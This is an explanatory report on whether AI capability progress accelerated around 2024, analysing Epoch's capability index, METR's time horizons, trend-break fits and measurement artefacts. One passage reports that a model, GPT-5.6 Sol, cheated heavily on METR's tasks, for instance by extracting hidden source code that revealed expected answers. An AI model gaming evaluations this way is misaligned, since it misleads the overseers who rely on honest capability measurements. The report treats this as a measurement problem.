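# Why measured AI capability progress appears to have sped up: the candidate explanations and the evidence

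## How AI progress is measured and how models are trained

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by giving successive models the same tests and comparing the results. Each test, called a benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The models discussed here are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude. These programs generate text and, with the right tools, can also write and run code or work through tasks with many steps.

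Most discussion of how fast the models improve rests on two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, condenses a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR introduced in 2025, expresses ability as a length of task: how long a job takes a skilled person if the model can complete such jobs, say, half the time. Both have risen faster since 2024 than they did before. Epoch AI puts the growth of the best available score at 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models of the older type, and METR (2026) estimates that horizons doubled about every 89 days from 2024 on, against 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Anthropic's models show a further rise in pace from October 2025, to 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to METR findings that appear in The Indian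 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Whether the change in pace will last depends partly on its cause. A new training method could give a one-off gain that runs out, while AI models that help build their successors could keep speeding up progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while, because weak models all score close to 0% and strong ones all score close to 100%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give the example of o1 and o3, two OpenAI models of different ability that would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Developers also test different models on different benchmarks, so many pairs of models have no score in common. Ho and colleagues address this by linking benchmarks through the models they share.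 If one model took tests A and B, and another took B and C, their results on B connect A and C.

The stitching relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It gives the probability of success as

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the test item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises around the point where ability equals difficulty. The function σ(x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0, so a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. In the ECI, the test-taker is an AI model, the item is a whole benchmark, and the probability becomes the model's predicted score on that benchmark.

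Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates discrimination with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (a = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (a = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

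The ECI is a linear scale in the sense that a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor anywhere on the scale. That factor is about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI.

A fitting procedure finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the observed benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not assume any particular trend over time. Epoch AI now also gives a margin of error for each model's ability score. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130, which is wide compared with a yearly gain of 6 or even 14 points.

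The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does stretching both while shrinking the slopes to match. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). A score of 150 means nothing on its own, and it makes no sense to call one model "15% better" than another on this scale. The choice of anchors doesn't affect whether progress appears to have sped up, because shifting or stretching a straight line leaves it straight. The assumption of an S-shaped curve matters more, because it determines how large a gain in ability a given rise in benchmark score represents.

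One number cannot fully describe a model, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The index measures a model's general level of ability, but the model may do better or worse than that level predicts on particular benchmarks. In their data, several Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images.

Anthropic maintains its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to an unofficial web summary titled *Epoch AI*. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not comparable point for point.

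### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is based on how long tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid skilled professionals to make timed attempts at most of them. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. A task's time rating is the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts (an average on a logarithmic scale, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating). Where no reliable human time exists, METR uses an estimate.

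Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and an automatic check marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted for each model. The formula has the same form as the ECI formula, with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty. The main difference is that difficulty in the ECI is estimated from the models' own results, while METR bases it on human working time.

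When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve equals 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour might therefore have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Because the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the same model should succeed at about 20% of five-hour tasks.

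AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people with no prior familiarity with the task. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

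The time horizon depends on the kind of task used to measure it. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. It puts the usual margin of error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. Long horizons are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more had measured human times, and in May it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

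METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a second-hand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update adds longer tasks and puts the time horizon of the best recent models at about a working week.

### What acceleration means on each scale

On a plot of the best ECI score at each date, steady progress appears as a straight line, and acceleration makes the line steeper. A trend break is a date at which the fitted slope changes.

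Time horizons grow exponentially, so they curve upward on an ordinary chart even when the rate of progress is constant. For example, a horizon that rises from one hour to two in seven months, and from two hours to four in the next seven, looks like it is accelerating but is doubling at a steady rate. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of the horizon, which shows steady doubling as a straight line. They describe the line's slope by the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double along the fitted trend. Progress is accelerating if the doubling time is getting shorter.

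A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year, which is about 3.3 for seven months and 8 for four months. Growth from one hour to a 40-hour working week takes a little over five doublings, or about three years at the slower rate and 21 months at the faster one.

The two scales agree reasonably well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from their ability scores to the logarithm of METR's horizons and got an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that the horizon doubled with roughly every 5 ECI points. By that rule, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 10 months at 6 points a year.

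Equal steps on either scale may not be equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI models than 2-minute tasks, so a model can progress from one to the other with little real improvement.

### How developers train a model

Training a language model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its output improves by some standard. The first and traditionally largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Pretraining gives the model its knowledge of language and facts, and makes it tend to reproduce what people write. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, so that it answers questions helpfully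 instead of just continuing the text.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score or reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Before 2024, developers had used it to fit answers to human preferences. In 2024 they also began using it on hard problems, mainly in mathematics and programming, where an automatic check can supply the reward.

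OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, was the first prominent result. It is a reasoning model, which means it has learned to write out a long chain of thought, with intermediate steps and corrections, before it answers. According to *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, developers start with an ordinary pretrained model, let it generate chains of thought, and reinforce those that end in a correct solution. Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon released reasoning models too. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of long worked examples before the reinforcement learning, so training can combine the two methods.

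Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. Developers can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it attempt the same problem many times and then selecting one answer. OpenAI used the second method when o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI with 1,024 attempts at each problem. A benchmark score therefore depends on the amount of inference compute as well as on the model.

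The timing of the 2024 break is not enough to identify its cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

### The candidate explanations

Several of the proposed causes could be at work at once. Training on automatically checkable rewards may let developers remove a model's recurring errors faster than before. Models may also generalise better, so that fixing one error also fixes many rarer ones on tasks outside the training set. Longer reasoning could raise scores because models now spend more computation on each answer. Developers may have expanded training compute and data more quickly, or learned to get more out of both. AI models may be speeding up the research that goes into newer models. Part of the measured speed-up could also come from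 the choice of tasks or the way the scales are built, rather than from faster improvement in the models.

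## How large the 2024 speed-up was and when it began

An explanation for the speed-up has to match both its size and its timing. It is fairly clear that the pace of progress roughly doubled, but harder to establish when, because the best-fitting date for the change is several months before o1, the first prominent reasoning model.

### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI first estimated the break from 149 models that appeared between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a new record on release and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 break dates and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

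Two lines with a movable break always fit at least as well as one line, because they have four adjustable numbers instead of two. Epoch AI compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra adjustable numbers, and both favoured the break. The difference in BIC corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the break. Someone who initially gave the break a 50% probability would raise it to about 85%, while someone who started at 20% would raise it to only 59%.

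Epoch AI also refitted the lines to many random resamples of the data, in which some models appear more than once and others drop out. The break beat the single line in about 90% of resamples on AIC and 80% on BIC. The resamples also gave a 90% interval for each estimate:

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| ECI points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
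| Speed-up factor | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The pace before the break is less certain than the pace after it. Four of the 17 records date from before 2023, and Epoch AI warns that scores from that period are highly uncertain. The early pace was also uneven. The record climbed steeply in early 2022, then gained only 1.5 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. However, Epoch AI reports that leaving out the oldest models does not substantially change its conclusions.

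Epoch AI's later estimate avoids the problem by starting with GPT-4. Using scores as they stood on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record scores among reasoning models and another to the record scores among all other models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. The reasoning line is also higher on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, at 137.3 against about 132.6. That gap of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

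### METR's doubling times

The size of the speed-up in METR's time horizons depends heavily on where the trend line starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full series, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

METR's earlier set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, according to the post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. After METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, the estimate was about 129 days (95% interval: 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

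Doubling times of 196 and 89 days suggest a speed-up of 2.2 times, but the two periods overlap. The full series includes the recent fast years, so progress before 2024 must have been slower than 196 days per doubling. But a line that starts in 2024 is steeper because it begins near the end of a flat stretch. In the METR results that Epoch AI lists, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, which set an ECI record in February 2024, reached only 6.4 minutes.

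Epoch AI found a smaller break in METR's data, a 40% acceleration in October 2024. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Both measures point to faster progress, but estimates of the speed-up range from 1.4 times to more than double the earlier pace.

### Eight curves on four measures

A single break is only one way to describe acceleration. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two that Epoch AI built with the same kind of statistical model as the ECI, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2.

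| Curve | Formula for the score at time t | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant pace |
| Reasoning split | separate a + bt for reasoning and other models | a jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet at a break | at most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | pace rises steadily |
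| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | pace keeps rising, how fast depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | score becomes infinite at t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, up to June 2024 for the ECI, and measured its errors in forecasting later scores. Then it added the next observation, refitted the curve and repeated the test until the data ran out, a procedure called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI had chosen beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off. A longer horizon would have been a harder test but would have left fewer results to score.

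The reasoning split did best on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, where reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single line did best. Epoch AI's main conclusions held when it prepared the data in different ways, such as using only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or interpolating between records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

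Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split. To test how stable the rankings were, Epoch AI removed single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, and ranked the curves again. It counted a curve among the best if it overtook the leader in at least 5% of these trials. More than one curve qualified on each measure, so the study gives strong evidence of acceleration but doesn't establish its shape.

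A sudden speed-up and a gradual one are hard to tell apart in a few years of data. Suppose progress runs at 8 ECI points a year for two years and then at 15 for two more. Subtracting the average slope of 11.5 leaves the bent line 3.5|t|, where t is years from the break. The parabola 1.75t² + 0.875 stays within 0.9 points of that line over all four years. Individual models' scores have margins of error of roughly 2 to 5 points, which would hide so small a difference. The gap grows to about 3 points half a year after the data end and to 6 points after a full year, so a six-month forecasting test covers only the period when the two curves begin to separate.

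The reasoning split also has an advantage over the other curves, because someone has to sort the models into reasoning and non-reasoning first. In its later analysis, Epoch AI classed every model up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, with seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. From March 2025 on, the label depends only on the release date, so it can't isolate the effect of written-out reasoning.

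### Did the change come before o1?

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, the break should come no earlier than September 2024, when o1-preview was released. Epoch AI's best estimate of the break's date is five months earlier, and its 90% interval ends more than three weeks before the release.

METR's horizons present the same difficulty. An informal reanalysis repeated the two-line fit a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the record-setting models. The median break was in late April 2024. The break came before late February 2024 in a quarter of the refits and before mid-May in 95% of them. The 5th percentile was the start of 2023. This suggests that the faster trend began before o1 and already included several models without written-out reasoning.

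One reply is that break dates from this kind of fit are unstable. Two lines with similar slopes can meet at many different dates and fit almost equally well, so a few models can change which date fits best. Epoch AI's analysis found a break in METR's data in October 2024, about six months later than the informal estimate and after the release of o1-preview rather than before it. Fitted breaks also tend to fall on or near the release date of a model in the data. Epoch AI's best-fitting break date for the ECI is one day before the release of GPT-4 Turbo, and the latest dates in the METR reanalysis cluster around the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. A break date that appears exact to the day may only reflect when companies released their models.

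Treating a single model differently can also shift the date. In the data behind the April 2024 estimate, Gemini 1.5 Pro appears once, with 132 points in May 2024. In the later data, Epoch AI splits it into a May version with 127 points and a September version with 133. A rough recalculation with the later dates moves the best break to about mid-May, still well before o1.

A more serious problem is that the two-line fit requires the lines to meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump. Suppose progress followed Epoch AI's two separate lines, with a jump of 4.7 points in September 2024 and a slope 7.8 points a year steeper from then on. The later line, extended backwards, crosses the earlier one about 0.6 years before the jump, in February 2024. A fit that has to join the lines will tend to put the break somewhere between the crossing point and the jump. An estimate of April 2024 is therefore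 compatible with a change that happened only in September. Resampling doesn't remove this bias, because every resample is fitted in the same way. Separate lines for models with and without written-out reasoning also describe METR's horizons well.

However, the non-reasoning models also improved unevenly. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points in under 11 months, to GPT-4.5. The second rise is about 11 points a year, which is much closer to the pace of reasoning models than to the 6 points a year of the trend line for the whole period. The scores are uncertain by several points and the comparison starts at the end of a flat stretch, so it probably exaggerates the change. Still, it suggests that something besides written-out reasoning had begun to help by mid-2024.

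Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, offers a possible answer. It was not a reasoning model but was unusually good at software engineering, and some observers suspected that Anthropic had already trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. According to Epoch AI's listing of results on METR's first set of tasks, it had a horizon of 19 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview three months later. Anthropic's updated version of October 2024 reached 30 minutes. The margins of error overlap widely, but these figures don't show the clear lead that o1-preview should have had if written-out reasoning were the main source of progress on such tasks.

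On the broader ECI, the updated Sonnet scored 134, below o1-mini's 137. Training on automatically checked code would produce strength concentrated in software, but better programming data could too, so this pattern doesn't show how Anthropic trained the model. If Anthropic did train it on automatically checked code, then training on checkable rewards began to raise the frontier before developers used it to teach models long chains of thought. Reinforcement learning from human preferences fits the dates much less well, because OpenAI's InstructGPT already used it in January 2022.

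The evidence places the start of the speed-up in 2024, most likely between spring and autumn. This rules out causes that took effect only in 2025. The estimated start is a few months from o1's release, but the estimate is too imprecise for that gap to rule out reasoning models.

### Has the faster rate lasted?

There is no slowdown in the ECI data up to September 2026. Epoch AI scores o1-mini at 136.6 points, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at 162.5. The record rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at about the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI first estimated the post-break pace using data only to December 2025. Extending that estimate to Claude Fable 5's release date gives a record of 163.

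This steadiness is also evidence against a pace that keeps rising, though only mild evidence. In the calculation above, the parabola was about 3 points higher than the straight line by mid-2026, half a year after the data ended, and the actual record stayed close to the line. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159 to 166, which is too wide to rule out a rising pace, but the result makes the steepest of the eight curves less likely. The overall frontier has therefore followed a straight line since late 2024, although Anthropic's own models show a further break in late 2025.

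No model in the data beat Claude Fable 5's score between June and the end of August 2026, and by then the trend line was 2.5 points above that record. A wait that long is normal, since more than three months passed between o1 and the next record in early 2025.

Results from newer models will help test whether the pace has changed again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the programming benchmark FrontierSWE v2, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The ECI trend line reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. A single new record would suggest another change in pace only if it fell well outside that range.

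## How the speed-up could be an artefact of measurement

A trend line can steepen because models improve faster or because the measurement changes. Around 2024, new kinds of benchmark appeared and developers changed how they train models. METR has since revised its tasks and its calculations. Each of these changes could exaggerate the speed-up, as could the choice of baseline period.

### Scales without natural units

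A ranking is enough to show that one model is better than another, but showing that progress has doubled its pace requires a scale on which steps of the same size always represent the same amount of improvement. Degrees Celsius work this way, though it is doubtful whether any measure of AI capability does.

The size of an advance in METR's results depends on the scale used. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of a little over five hours, and Opus 4.6, which followed about two months later, had one of about twelve. That upgrade added more hours than all the progress from the first language models to Opus 4.5, but it was only slightly more than one doubling out of many. Researchers prefer to count in doublings because the trend is then closer to a straight line, but this doesn't prove that every doubling requires the same improvement in ability.

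The ECI has a similar weakness, because its units depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The method also assumes that the curves for different benchmarks differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores support little more than a ranking of the models.

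An arbitrary scale would make progress appear to speed up in 2024 only if the same improvement happened to count for more units in the range that frontier models were then crossing. One sceptical argument is that this happened on both measures at once.

The speed-up in the ECI may come from a change in the available benchmarks. Many new ones appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. As more of these tests enter the index, what it measures becomes closer to reasoning ability, and reasoning models score higher. An informal analysis of Epoch AI's data found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks, as one would expect if they particularly suit newer models.

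WeirdML V2, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is a single benchmark that separates models only weakly, so its result also fits this account. Epoch AI offers other explanations. WeirdML V2 allows only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

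METR's suite combines different sets of tasks in a similar way. Of its 228 tasks, 66 are very short software actions, most of which take a person seconds, and 157 come from a set of longer tasks called HCAST. A long task is roughly a chain of short ones. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step chain 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 36% of the time. That improvement roughly doubles the odds of success on a single step and quadruples them on the chain. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks and measured progress depended on the long ones. If so, the ECI and the time horizon do not confirm each other, because the same flaw distorts both.

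The timing doesn't fit METR's data well. GPT-4 already had a horizon of several minutes in March 2023, longer than the tasks in the short set, and horizons then barely changed for a year. METR (2026) also found that leaving out the short tasks changes its results by less than 10%. It has not yet tried giving each task its own slope, which would test the idea more directly.

The objection is harder to dismiss for the ECI. A direct test would follow one fixed set of benchmarks over the whole period, but few benchmarks are both easy enough for GPT-4 and hard enough for current models. A stretched scale would affect all models with the same scores equally, so it does not easily explain why reasoning models started nearly 5 points above the trend for other models in September 2024. However, a bias towards reasoning tests could have enlarged that gap by an unknown amount.

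### Benchmarks and training shape each other

Benchmark builders mostly choose tasks that current models fail but new ones may manage within a year or two, as METR acknowledges of its own tasks. These tasks may come disproportionately from areas where progress is about to happen. Developers also train their models for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. In the worst case, test questions or answers end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. Training on similar tasks is a less serious problem because it improves real skills, though perhaps only on tasks of that kind.

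The measured acceleration could be misleading because in 2024 developers expanded reinforcement learning, which can use any task that a program can mark automatically. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would need tasks more realistic than those developers train on, and it says these are hard to produce. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it measured in mathematics and programming may not extend to work whose results are harder to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam similarly criticises automatic marking for favouring clear-cut tasks over messy real work.

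METR can partly check for contamination, because 34 of its 228 tasks are public and the rest are private. If developers had trained on the public tasks, their models should do worse when METR counts only the private ones. For most models the 50% horizon changes by no more than 5 to 10%, sometimes upwards. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

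Almost all of that difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in machine-learning research. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of its attempts, compared with 0 to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also good at other similar optimisation problems. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the measurement.

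The check can't detect training on similar tasks, which would raise scores on the private ones too. Such training could be unintentional. METR's first suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that frontier models crossed in 2025, and their topics were public. If this training also improves results on private tasks, then models really are getting better at that type of work, but that doesn't show that they are improving equally fast at everything else.

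### Changes to METR's tasks and calculations

METR's revision of January 2026 made the recent trend steeper. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, generally because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Older models came out lower on the new suite and newer ones higher:

| | First suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
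| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also moved to new testing software, but three models got nearly the same horizons on the revised tasks with the old and new software. The revision explains only part of the speed-up, because progress since 2024 was already 1.8 times as fast as over the full series on the first suite, compared with 2.2 times on the revised one.

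The March 2026 correction mattered less. METR's fitting procedure had included a penalty that made each model's success curve too shallow, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the recent pace.

Errors in the human times may matter more. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, so models with horizons close to the length of those tasks get horizons that are too long. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40% but makes little difference for models before Opus 4.5. This bias could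 make progress since late 2025 look faster than it was, but it can't explain a break in the trend in 2024.

Most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so METR's researchers estimate their length. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if those estimates are consistently off, the measured acceleration in 2025 could be wrong.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these uncertainties matter. A systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount does not affect the doubling time. The analysis could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks. If so, their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and correcting for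 this would probably make the speed-up larger.

The suite also has a ceiling. Metavert reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours, and it gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR (2026) had already described the revised suite as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report.

Cheating makes the results for strong models even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

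| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

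Results from this suite therefore provide little evidence about whether progress sped up again in 2026. But in 2024, frontier horizons were still under an hour, far below the ceiling.

### Horizons that accelerate by construction

Even with perfect measurement, time horizons could grow faster and faster while ability improved at a constant rate. A programmer who can handle a one-hour job may need new skills for a two-hour job, such as planning and keeping track of earlier decisions, but one who can manage a week-long project probably needs fewer new skills for a two-week project. If the same is true of AI models, each doubling of the time horizon takes less improvement than the one before.

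Suppose a model's ability grows by one unit a month, and successive doublings need 6, 5, 4 and 3 units:

| Growth in horizon | Ability needed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 hours | 6 units | 6 months |
| 2 to 4 hours | 5 units | 5 months |
| 4 to 8 hours | 4 units | 4 months |
| 8 to 16 hours | 3 units | 3 months |

The doubling time falls by half, although the model improves no faster at the end than at the beginning.

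METR accepts that something like this should happen eventually, because an AI system that could do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of tasks it could complete. There is little evidence on how quickly doublings become easier. In one forecasting model, changing the assumption about this moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI models than 2-minute tasks. This suggests that the effect may have mattered in 2024, when frontier models crossed much of that range. On the revised suite, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 60 minutes in February 2025. The horizon doubled every 80 days between those two models, and about every 113 days over the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5.

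Part of the first burst may therefore come from an easy stretch of the scale, though the horizons for individual models are too uncertain to confirm this. The later pace was still much faster than one doubling every 196 days. The ECI, which doesn't rely on human working times, also shows a break.

### A slow baseline and more frequent releases

A speed-up compares two periods, so an unusually slow first period makes an ordinary second one look fast. The measured capability of the best models rose little in the year after GPT-4, and some of that apparent pause may be measurement error. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable than GPT-4, yet METR's margins of error for the two overlap substantially. If METR's tasks missed real progress in that period, the later trend line starts too low and rises too steeply.

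If the horizon had really doubled every 196 days between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, GPT-4o's horizon would have been about 16 minutes, which is above both METR's measurement of 5 minutes and its interval of 3 to 10 minutes. Growth from 16 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes gives a doubling time of 129 days, compared with 93 days from the measured starting point. By this rough calculation, the speed-up would shrink from 2.1 times to 1.5 times.

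The same concern applies to the late-2025 break in Anthropic's models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. If a company's internal models improve steadily and it releases one a year, its best public model is on average six months behind its best internal one. With monthly releases, the average lag is about two weeks. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore cut the average lag by five and a half months. Measured over a single year, that would make progress look almost 50% faster.

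However, Epoch AI still found the acceleration after interpolating between records to remove this effect. More frequent releases would also give only a temporary boost, but the faster pace on the ECI has lasted about two years.

### How much of the 2024 break survives

Several of these effects could have acted together. A calculation that allows for this can start from the hypothetical 16 minutes for GPT-4o and use a low estimate for Opus 4.6. When METR counts only private tasks and applies its rough correction for errors in human times, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 5 hours 20 minutes. Growth from 16 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes in 21 months means a doubling every 146 days. That is still 1.3 times as fast as the long-run trend, even though each of these choices lowers the estimated growth rate.

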